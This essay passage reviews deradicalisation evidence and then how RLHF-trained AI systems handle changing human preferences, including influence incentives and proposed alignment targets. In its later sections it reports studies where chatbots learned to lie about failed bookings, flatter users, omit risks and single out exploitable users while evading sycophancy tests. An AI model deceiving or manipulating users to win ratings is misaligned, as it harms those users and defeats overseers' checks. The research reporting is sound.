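There is also little evidence on whether police work with communities reduces radicalisation. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) describes two reviews, one of community policing and one of partnerships between the police and other agencies. Each found only one study that measured an effect on radicalisation, and it was the same study. It evaluated a Muslim-led community programme in the United States and found small to medium improvements in participants' self-reports. On one question, about making friends with people of other races, the comparison group did better.

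There is more research on people who have already been involved in extremism, though most of it is weak. *Systematic Review on the Outcomes of Tertiary Prevention Programs* screened 11,836 publications up to 2019 and kept 17. On average, programmes that tried to change beliefs were harder to run and less successful than those that helped people leave a group and return to ordinary life. Education and job training did better than religious instruction or online arguments against extremist ideas. A check of studies from 2020 to 2024 suggested the same.

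We would expect this if most adults' outlooks are settled, because it is easier to teach Jonas a new trade than to change his convictions. But the difference may partly be due to measurement. Staff can see whether a client has a job, but they have to take his word for what he believes.

### The Sri Lankan programme

The best-known positive evidence comes from Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers fought for an independent Tamil state from 1983 until the army defeated them in 2009. The government then put about 12,000 people it regarded as former members through a rehabilitation programme. The programme separated leaders from followers and offered job training, art, yoga and counselling. Successful Tamils, including businesspeople and film stars, acted as mentors. Kruglanski, who helped to study the programme, saw it as a test of his theory that people turn to violence to matter. If the theory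 is right, giving them another way to matter should weaken their support for violence.

*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. The first compared 490 people who received the full programme with 111 who received a minimal version, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. Both groups answered questions at the start and end of a year about their support for violent extremism, which fell more among those in the full programme. The second study found that 179 released detainees held less extreme views than 144 similar Tamils who had never fought. Former detainees who still had ties to other former fighters were more extreme than those who didn't.

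This study had a comparison group, repeated questions and a sample of 601, which is more than most research in this field has. The comparison matters because support for the Tigers might have fallen after their defeat anyway. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The bigger problem is that the detainees may not have answered honestly. IRIN's *Sri Lanka* reported three years after the war that former fighters had to complete the programme to receive an amnesty, and otherwise faced terrorism charges. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a fierce critique of the research, adds that the centres' staff were present while detainees filled in the questionnaires. The detainees therefore had good reason to say that they had given up violence. The pressure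 continued after release, since many had to report to the authorities regularly. The Tamils in the comparison group probably had less to fear from answering honestly.

The same critique questions how extreme the detainees were before the programme. Many had been forced to join the Tigers or had spent only days with them, and by the government's count only 1,351 had been leaders or heavily involved in fighting. This could explain why they seemed moderate after their release, but not why support fell faster in the full programme. The critique also cites public sources that link two of the researchers to the programme, one as an adviser and the other as a former head.

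Any real change in attitudes may also have faded after release. Kruglanski and colleagues warned in 2014 that this could happen, depending on who people spent time with back in their communities.

Experiences of the programme varied widely. In Sapan News' *What has a little known post war rehabilitation programme for former combatants* (2026), one former fighter said that it had helped her change her attitude to civilians and find a decent job. The critique cites a report by United Nations investigators, who identified eight rehabilitation centres where detainees suffered abuses such as torture and sexual violence. A programme with such abuses wouldn't be a model for other countries even if it did reduce support for violence.

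### How big would a trial have to be?

Better studies are possible, but a trial that measured violence itself would have to be enormous. Suppose 1% of people released after terrorism offences reoffend, and a programme halves this to 0.5%. The number of people needed in each half of the trial is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the programme (0.01) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.005). The 1.96 keeps the risk of mistaking luck for an effect at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The trial would need about 4,700 people in each half, or 9,400 altogether. Even then, the result would depend on about 47 reoffenders in the half without the programme and 23 in the half with it.

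Channel's panels assessed roughly 1,470 cases in the year to March 2022. If the same rates applied to those people, a trial would have to enrol every case for more than six years, and half of them would have to go without help. In a more realistic trial with 200 people in each group, the expected number of violent people would be two without the programme and one with it. That difference would almost certainly not be statistically significant, even though the programme had halved the number of violent people.

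Researchers need far fewer people if they measure attitudes instead. About 175 in each half would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. But hardly anyone with extremist attitudes becomes violent, so a programme could improve the average attitude without affecting the few who would. Researchers also don't agree on the right measure. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, wrote that there was no consensus on what success meant, or even on what it meant to reform a terrorist.

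Withholding help from someone who may be dangerous is also hard to defend. Researchers could instead give everyone the usual programme and choose at random who gets something extra, such as a mentor or support at home. Such a trial couldn't show whether the usual programme works, but researchers could use the results to improve it gradually. The trial should follow people for several years, because some of the change may be temporary.

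### Finding the few who will become violent

A programme could do more good if staff knew who was going to become violent, but even an excellent test would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million will turn violent, and a test flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly.

Real tools are much less accurate than this. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies published up to the end of 2021, which covered six tools and 1,106 people. One tool, a German scale for Islamist extremism, is actuarial, meaning it uses a fixed rule to turn a person's characteristics into a score. The other five list things for assessors to consider and leave the final judgement to them. The ERG22+, for example, has 22 indicators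 of a person's involvement with a cause, intention to do harm and ability to do it. The TRAP-18 focuses on attackers who act alone.

The TRAP-18 has the most impressive result, a correlation of 0.62 between its ratings and what people did. In a study of 100 attackers and 100 other people, a tool with that correlation might flag 81 of the attackers and 19 of the others. The table compares the imaginary test with a tool of this accuracy, used on 1,000 people already reported as a concern. It assumes that 10 of the 1,000 will become violent.

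| | Imaginary test, whole population | Tool with a correlation of 0.62, referred people |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Will become violent | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,999 | 188 |
| Flagged people who will become violent | 0.9% | 4% |

The less accurate tool does better here because violence is a hundred times more common among the people it is used on. Even so, it is wrong about 24 of every 25 people it flags, and it misses two of the ten who will become violent.

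The figure of 0.62 is also probably too high. In every study behind it, the outcome was already known when the researchers assessed the cases. Some studies used convenient outcomes, such as whether someone had stopped an attack, which depends on the police as well as on the attacker. The results also varied widely between studies. The most important test is to assess people first and then wait to see who becomes violent, and none of the 20 studies did this.

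There isn't enough evidence to say which tool is best. The questions on the ERG22+ are more consistent with one another than those on the IVP, a British guide to identifying vulnerable people, but that doesn't show that either tool predicts violence. Only one study checked whether a tool agreed with other measures of the same thing, and it found that the tool, the MLG-V2, did not. In research settings, different assessors usually agreed well, scoring from 0.76 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In one of the two studies of everyday practice, agreement fell as low as 0.47. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful checklists for planning how to help people, but that nobody should base an important security decision on them alone.

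False alarms can lead to surveillance, stigma and longer prison sentences, and they use up money that could help someone else. Neyroud and colleagues warn that programmes often choose their risk factors without good evidence, which can stigmatise whole communities and make radicalisation more likely. If Jonas had only been venting about the airlines, a police visit might have given him a grievance against the state too.

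### Who decides what counts as extremism?

A government that runs one of these programmes also decides whose values need changing. In 2021 Sri Lanka introduced regulations that allowed up to two years' detention without trial for "rehabilitation", according to Human Rights Watch. An opinion piece in Sri Lanka Brief compares the plan to China's camps for Uyghurs. One former detainee of those camps recalled being held with women who had no connection to extremism or violence, and came to believe that the camps' real purpose was to break the ties that keep a culture alive. Officials evaluating such a camp could report a large change in values as a success.

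One reply is that programmes should aim at violence and leave the rest of a person's beliefs alone. Kruglanski and colleagues' account allows for this because it separates a person's general values from an ideology that justifies terrorism. Such an ideology combines a grievance, someone to blame for it, and the claim that violence against them is right and effective. A person can have values that most people find abhorrent without accepting that claim. On this approach, if Jonas gave up violence, his case manager should count the programme as a success even if he still loathed the airlines and campaigned against them every weekend. The evidence on tertiary programmes also favours this narrower aim, since helping people to leave a violent group seems to work better than trying to change their beliefs.

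The reply works best for people who have already been violent. Secondary programmes deal mostly with people who have done nothing violent, so staff have to judge them by what they say and whom they know, which makes it much harder to leave their beliefs out of the assessment. Governments also decide what counts as violent extremism, and an unscrupulous one can stretch the term to cover peaceful opponents. Making programmes voluntary would give people like Jonas some protection, because they could refuse help they didn't think they needed. Lewis and colleagues found that practitioners also tend to prefer voluntary programmes, but it is unclear whether these work better, and the people who cause most concern may be the least willing to join.

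## What goes wrong when an AI is trained on preferences that change?

Deradicalisation programmes set out to change what people want. Companies that build chatbots usually mean to take what people want as given and satisfy it. But nobody can write "helpful" as a formula, so developers have people compare answers and train the system on their choices. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers now also use written principles and AI-generated examples, but human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

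### From choices to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that fits their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, while keeping it close to an earlier version so that it doesn't chase the score too far. A common formula for the reward model is:

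P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If A scores one point higher than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

Training treats preferences as fixed because r depends on the question and the answer but not on the date. Suppose a travel assistant has a record of 100 choices by Lena, who took the train the first 80 times and then, after her values changed, flew the last 20 times. The best fit scores the train about 1.4 points above flying, so the model predicts that she will take the train 80% of the time. That was never true of her, because she used to take it every time and now never does. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference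 Modeling* (2026) points out that most developers also pool many people's choices into a single reward model, so Lena's choices get mixed with Jonas's.

A system's *preference target* is the set of preferences it is trained to satisfy. The target goes out of date if people change and the system keeps serving their old preferences, which could happen even if AI had no influence on anyone. In the other failure, the system itself changes people's preferences, because doing so earns more reward than satisfying the ones they already have.

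### When the target goes out of date

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how steady people are in the kind of choices that developers train on. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children they had, how much they used to drink and how many years of life a transplant would give them. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

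When people saw the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

The team also trained simple AI models to predict the choices, and compared people who gave steady answers and seemed to follow the same rule in every session with people who did neither. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. With a single model trained on everyone, the difference was only 5 points, but that model made more errors for both groups.

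Much of this could be noise. If someone with fixed values departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfect model of those values will be wrong 20% of the time. There were also some signs of real change. The rules a person seemed to follow in two sessions were less similar when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). In the unsteady group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. But the team had put people in this group partly because their rules kept shifting, so the errors were bound to grow.

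Changes in people's answers over two weeks show that the answers are unstable, but they don't establish value drift, because they may soon fade. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods but haven't tested this.

The choices also don't show why people changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

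A reward model can also go out of date without anybody changing their mind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The table shows how often two of Meta's reward models correctly predicted which reply the paid annotators would prefer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Batch of comparisons (2024) | Model trained on data up to September | Model trained on data up to December |
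|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| October | 57.2% | 73.5% |
| November | 55.8% | 75.4% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% |

Within a month, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, almost chance, on a harder set of comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters. The annotators were more likely judging new material than changing their tastes, since Meta kept updating the chatbots and their features. If their tastes had changed, a single model would have struggled to fit both the September and the December choices, but the December model fitted both.

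### The cost of forgetting

The obvious remedy for an outdated target is to rely more on recent choices than old ones. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives older choices exponentially less weight. It performed well in theory and in experiments where a standard method got worse. Keeping the chatbot close to an earlier version doesn't solve the problem, because this limits how much the chatbot changes but doesn't correct the reward. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an assistant that keeps an explicit record of a user's preferences and updates it when they change, for example when the user has a new favourite drink.

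Even a system that adapts will do badly for a while when preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) reports a simulation in which 75% of users swapped their likes and dislikes over three rounds. Every method's reward fell sharply during those rounds. Once preferences settled, a method that kept trying different options finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best. This is a severe test, since the typical Dutch adult kept much the same priorities for twelve years.

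Forgetting old choices also makes a model less accurate when people's preferences haven't changed. Suppose Lena's preferences are settled, but the model gives each of her choices 10% less weight than the one after it. However many choices she makes, the model will never learn more from them than it would from about 19 equally weighted ones. A developer therefore needs to know how fast people's preferences change before deciding how fast a system should forget old choices.

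### When an old profile holds someone back

An assistant with an outdated picture of its user could also slow the user's own development. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. It represents a person's values as a point, V, and the assistant's stored picture of them as another point, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would suit the person's surroundings best. At each step, the first two points move:

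change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V) + the pull of friends + chance

The assistant updates its picture of the person at speed λ, and the person learns from their surroundings at speed w. The person also moves towards the assistant's picture at speed α, because they rely on the assistant and it treats them according to that picture. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but acknowledges in a footnote that it could be seen as a kind of influence.

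If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, and friends and chance play no part, the person ends up behind by:

lag = (v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

With w at 0.05, someone without an assistant lags 20 steps behind their surroundings. An assistant with α and λ both at 0.1, the values used in most of the simulations, doubles the lag to 40 steps. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps. A strong influence therefore does less harm if the assistant updates quickly.

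People may not notice that the assistant is holding them back. The distance between a person and the assistant's picture of them settles at v ÷ λ, however strong the pull is. Lena would see the same mismatch whether the assistant slowed her down a lot or hardly affected her, so a stronger pull would give her no more reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They also simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant. After one extreme and sudden change in their surroundings, people whose assistants pulled weakly soon recovered, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed stuck and kept using them.

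The delay could spread to society, because institutions partly follow what people value. If institutions adapt to those values as fast as people learn from their surroundings, an assistant with the usual settings slows social change by a third.

None of these numbers comes from human data, and the model partly builds in the conclusion that the assistant's pull is harmful. It assumes that a person's surroundings define the best values to have, and that the assistant can only pull people back towards their old values. If Jonas spent his time on a forum that was sliding into extremism, an assistant that held him to his old values might do him good. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes right. They propose weakening the pull when a person falls behind their surroundings, but the assistant would need to know which values the person ought to be moving towards.

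### When the system moves the target

In that model the assistant has nothing to gain from changing anyone. To see how a system could gain, it helps to describe its task as engineers do, as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The system is always in some *state*, such as the point at which a video has just ended. It chooses an *action*, such as which video to show next. It then receives a *reward*, a number such as the user's rating, and moves to a new state. Training looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over a certain number of steps, called the *horizon*. In an ordinary MDP, taking the same action in the same state and reaching the same new state always earns the same reward.

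Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* has five parts:

- S, the possible states
- A, the possible actions
- Θ, the possible conditions of the person, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each condition θ
- T, the probability of each next state and next condition, given the present ones and the action

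The same person can rate the same video differently at different times, and the AI's actions can change the person as well as the situation.

The definition does not specify which ratings to add up. Recommendation systems trained for long-term engagement count clicks as they happen, so they score each step by what the person wants at that moment.

Suppose Jonas rates ordinary travel videos at 6 and extreme videos about the airlines at −5. The system can use one step to nudge him, perhaps with a bitter complaint about a cancelled flight, and that step is worth 0. After that, he rates extreme videos at 10 and ordinary ones at 1. The table compares showing him ordinary videos throughout with nudging him first and then showing him extreme ones.

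| Horizon | Ordinary videos | Nudge, then extreme videos, by his ratings at the time | Nudge, then extreme videos, by his original ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 steps | 18 | 20 | −10 |
| 4 steps | 24 | 30 | −15 |
| 5 steps | 30 | 40 | −20 |

Over five steps, serving Jonas as he is scores 5 × 6 = 30. Nudging him scores 0 + 4 × 10 = 40, so a system trained on his ratings at the time will learn to nudge. By his original ratings, nudging scores 0 + 4 × (−5) = −20. The shortest horizon at which nudging scores higher on his ratings at the time is three steps, with 20 against 18.

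The extra reward is an *influence incentive*. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates one if every policy that maximises it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Nobody has to intend this, because training favours policies that earn a higher total reward, and here earning the highest total involves changing Jonas's preferences.

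Asking Jonas afterwards wouldn't reveal a problem either. By his new ratings, five ordinary videos would have been worth only 5, so he would be glad of the change. We can't tell from the numbers whether he is right to be glad. If the nudge were a first piano lesson and the "extreme" content were Bach, the table would be the same, but most people would approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Which of a person's ratings should count is a moral question as well as a technical one.

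### Why a short horizon helps but is no cure

A system that planned only one or two steps ahead would not nudge Jonas. Some kinds of influence take longer than a short horizon allows, and others lose more reward at first than they can recover within it. The smaller the later gain, the longer it takes to make up the initial loss. If the nudge raised Jonas's rating of extreme videos only to 7, it would not produce a net gain until the eighth step.

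Over a long enough horizon, though, even a small gain outweighs the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy for a long enough horizon will change the person.

Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, because some influence raises ratings immediately. Suppose Jonas rates a video with a misleading title at 8, but then trusts the feed less and rates every later video 3 points lower. A system that optimises only the next rating will choose misleading videos every time. Over five steps, their ratings will total 8 + 4 × 5 = 28, while five ordinary videos rated 6 each would total 30. A system with a longer horizon could take the loss of trust into account, and Carroll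 and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons also make a system worse at anything that takes time, such as teaching someone a language.

Chatbots can have the problem too, even when they are trained on only one reply at a time. People rate a reply after reading it, so flattering them or hiding a mistake can raise the rating.

### Do systems act on the incentive?

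In an early test, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. The table shows how well each recommender satisfied users' current preferences and their initial ones.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
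| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst when judged by their initial ones, as in Jonas's case. The one-step recommender also shifted people's tastes, but less. The penalty discouraged shifts away from people's initial preferences and from those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. It reduced engagement somewhat but prevented most of the damage.

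The team designed the set-up so that the incentive would appear. Simulated users with certain tastes were more predictable, so the system could earn more reward by moving everyone towards those tastes. The experiment shows that a system can learn to exploit such an incentive through ordinary training, but not how often the incentive arises with real users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing. When users were undecided about something harmful,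 such as trying smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so optimising over a short horizon gave little protection.

In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the problem.

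Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly helped in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of making them.

Most of these chatbots learned to win approval rather than to change what people valued. Misleading someone about a booking is much easier than changing their values, and training tends to produce the easier behaviour first. The simulated users may also have been easier to exploit than real people. The researchers reply that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback that rewards such behaviour.

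### Evidence from real users

Real users seem to reward some of the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude called the user's partner "toxic" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. Severe cases of even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

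The team then examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it had written for them, which they often regretted. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training on such ratings could therefore reward the changes that people are least able to notice.

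Users rated whole conversations, and because these ratings are observational, nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. But reward models may not correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts designed to draw out bad replies, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential for distortion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences can bias the reward towards agreement and so make the trained model more sycophantic.

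Companies have a commercial reason to prevent the crudest forms of this. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a chatbot trained directly on thumbs-up could learn to flatter. Meta used these signals only to help select training examples. It had also seen problems from training too hard on an imperfect reward. Its reward model for user conversations rated one new version of the chatbot better 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how deeply people engaged with it fell by 2.9%.

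Meta still wanted to increase engagement. It gave randomly chosen users either a new version or the old one for seven days, and seven of the eight versions launched after the public release increased engagement, by as much as 19.4% on the same measure. A chatbot could pass this test by serving people better or by making them want to spend more time with chatbots, and Meta's report doesn't separate the two. Similarly, the feed experiment on X showed that an algorithm changed people's opinions, but not that the algorithm had learned to do so because doing so was rewarded.

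A longer version of Meta's test could show whether the new chatbot changed what users wanted or was just more enjoyable to talk to. Meta could keep the two groups on different versions for six months and then give everyone the same one. If the new version was just more enjoyable, the groups should soon chat equally often. If its former users kept chatting more, it would have changed what they wanted, or at least their habits.

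## Which of a person's changing values should an AI serve?

A developer who wants to serve Jonas has to decide which of his ratings to count, his initial ones (6 for ordinary videos and −5 for extreme ones) or the ones he has after the feed's nudge (1 and 10). Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to five steps, assuming that without the AI, Jonas would watch ordinary videos and keep his tastes.

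| Notion | Rule | What Jonas sees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Score every step by his ratings at the start | Ordinary videos (30, against −20 for nudging) |
| Real-time reward | Score each step by his ratings at that moment | A nudge, then extreme videos (40, against 30) |
| Myopic reward | Score only the next step, by his present ratings | Ordinary videos (6, against 0) |
| Final reward | Score every step by his ratings at the end | A nudge and extreme videos (40, against 30) |
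| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the ratings he would have had without the AI | Ordinary videos (30, against −20) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but never change how his preferences would have developed | Ordinary videos (30, with nudging ruled out) |
| ParetoUD | Do only what every possible Jonas would rate at least as highly as having no AI, and choose the best of what is left | Ordinary videos |
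| Privileged reward | Score every step by the one set of ratings the developer thinks correct | Depends on the developer |

Five of the eight leave Jonas alone, but each of them fails in other cases.

**The earlier self.** Initial reward protects Jonas only if he starts using the system before he changes. If he started afterwards, it would show him extreme videos and nudge him back whenever he began to lose interest, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every year might not help, because the system would have kept his tastes the same and he would give the same answer. The rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there because he wanted it when he was young.

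**The present self.** As the previous section showed, real-time reward gives an AI an incentive to change Jonas. Myopic reward removes that incentive by ignoring the future, but an AI using it would still favour clickbait, and it would show Jonas extreme videos if he already liked them.

**The later self.** The argument for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But this rule gives the earlier Jonas no say. The system could show him four extreme videos while he still hated them, then nudge him at the last step, and the converted Jonas would score the whole experience at 40.

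**The self without the AI.** Natural shifts reward allows people's values to develop, but it uses whatever values they would have had without the AI. Suppose Jonas had a probability p of coming to like extreme videos anyway. An ordinary video then scores 6 − 5p and an extreme one −5 + 15p, so the system switches to extreme videos once p passes 55%. The constrained rule forbids all influence, which would also rule out a good piano teacher or therapist. In most of the paper's examples, it leaves the system with nothing to do. Both rules also require the developer to know how Jonas would have developed without the AI. That is hard to define for a feed, since any order of videos may affect him.

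**All the selves together.** ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence if every self that Jonas could become considers it an improvement on having no AI. A better travel series, which the old Jonas would rate at 7 and the converted Jonas at 2, would pass. But any one self can veto a change, so the system may be unable to do anything where the selves disagree sharply.

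Privileged reward avoids the veto by letting the developer choose which version of Jonas the AI should serve. But the developer then has to know which version is right, and that was the original question.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They also give a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula would avoid the problem. The same ratings can describe a welcome change or an unwelcome one. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates them at 100 and −100 respectively. The same numbers describe Bob, the man who becomes a conspiracy theorist, though many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A developer could add detail to the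 model, but would then have to decide which details matter morally.

The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show that any of the rules fails often. A company could use a cautious rule for a news feed and a looser one for a language tutor. A general-purpose assistant does both jobs, so choosing a rule for it is harder. Still, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people have no theory of how to help friends whose tastes change, but they manage to do it.

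### What Jonas would want if he knew more

An AI could choose among Jonas's selves less arbitrarily by serving the one he would be if he learned the facts and thought hard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this for humanity as a whole, as the first aim of a superintelligent AI. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

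A harder case, closer to Jonas's, is that of Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred really wants. The system Yudkowsky proposes would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had matured together.

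People who begin with different values might still disagree after careful reflection. The old Jonas and the converted one could learn the same facts but weigh them differently, or change their minds in a different order and end up further apart, as Lena and Jonas did in the bounded-confidence model.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the system acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge, leaves options open where they don't, and shuts down safely if the wishes are too chaotic to work out. It needs more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. This makes the proposal safer, but less useful for the questions on which values have diverged most. Nobody knows how many such questions there are, because nobody can carry out the extrapolation. In the persuasion experiments, better information had more lasting effects on conspiracy beliefs than on policy opinions,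 which weakly suggests that it may settle only some disagreements.

Extrapolating a person's values also risks paternalism. Yudkowsky himself says that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too bad at it and too fond of interfering for others' "own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which shouldn't grant a fatal wish just because someone insists. Today's assistants seem closer to fallible people than to a superintelligence. An assistant could reasonably tell Jonas that his flight was cancelled because of fog and not out of malice, but it would have much less reason to act on what it predicted he would believe after ten years of studying moral philosophy.

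### Giving every self some weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew doesn't look for an ideal self. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* sets out the puzzle that gave his 2019 book its title: whether someone facing a choice like Paul's, about having a child, should go by their old values or their new ones. Pettigrew's answer is to take a weighted average across past, present and future selves:

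value of an option = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ is how good the option is by the first self's values, w₁ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the converted Jonas gets weight w and the old Jonas gets 1 − w. Five ordinary videos are worth 30 to the old Jonas and 5 to the converted one, so their weighted average value is 30 − 25w. Nudging is worth −20 to the old Jonas and 40 to the converted one, which averages to −20 + 60w. Nudging is therefore better if w is more than about 0.59. But this calculation counts the converted Jonas's opinion even if he is never converted. If only selves who come to exist should count, ordinary videos are worth the full 30, and nudging is better only if w is more than about 0.83.

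An average like this favours intense feelings. If the nudge made Jonas a fanatic who rated extreme videos at 30 instead of 10, the first threshold would fall from 0.59 to 0.30. A system could then justify converting him by making his new preferences stronger. The calculation also assumes that a 10 from one Jonas means the same as a 10 from the other, which Carroll and colleagues doubt.

Pettigrew's method can deal with the fanatic by giving little weight to values that came from manipulation. But a developer would have to identify manipulation before setting the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them.

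### Rules for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the basic target of alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a single score can't show why someone wants something or whether they can compare it with everything else they care about. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone the system affects should help agree on them.

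This separates cases that the ratings could not. A music teacher is supposed to change a pupil's tastes, and a personal trainer is supposed to nudge, but a travel assistant should not recruit people for a political movement, even if they end up happy. It also includes the interests of people other than the user. Airline staff have an obvious interest in how a feed affects Jonas, but none of the eight notions includes that interest when only Jonas gives ratings.

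However, people can set bad standards. A government that broadens the definition of "extremism" to include peaceful opponents could also broaden the duties of a good assistant. Roles also don't settle some hard cases. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders it to get her a burger. Someone could argue that a good assistant would obey her, or that it would refuse.

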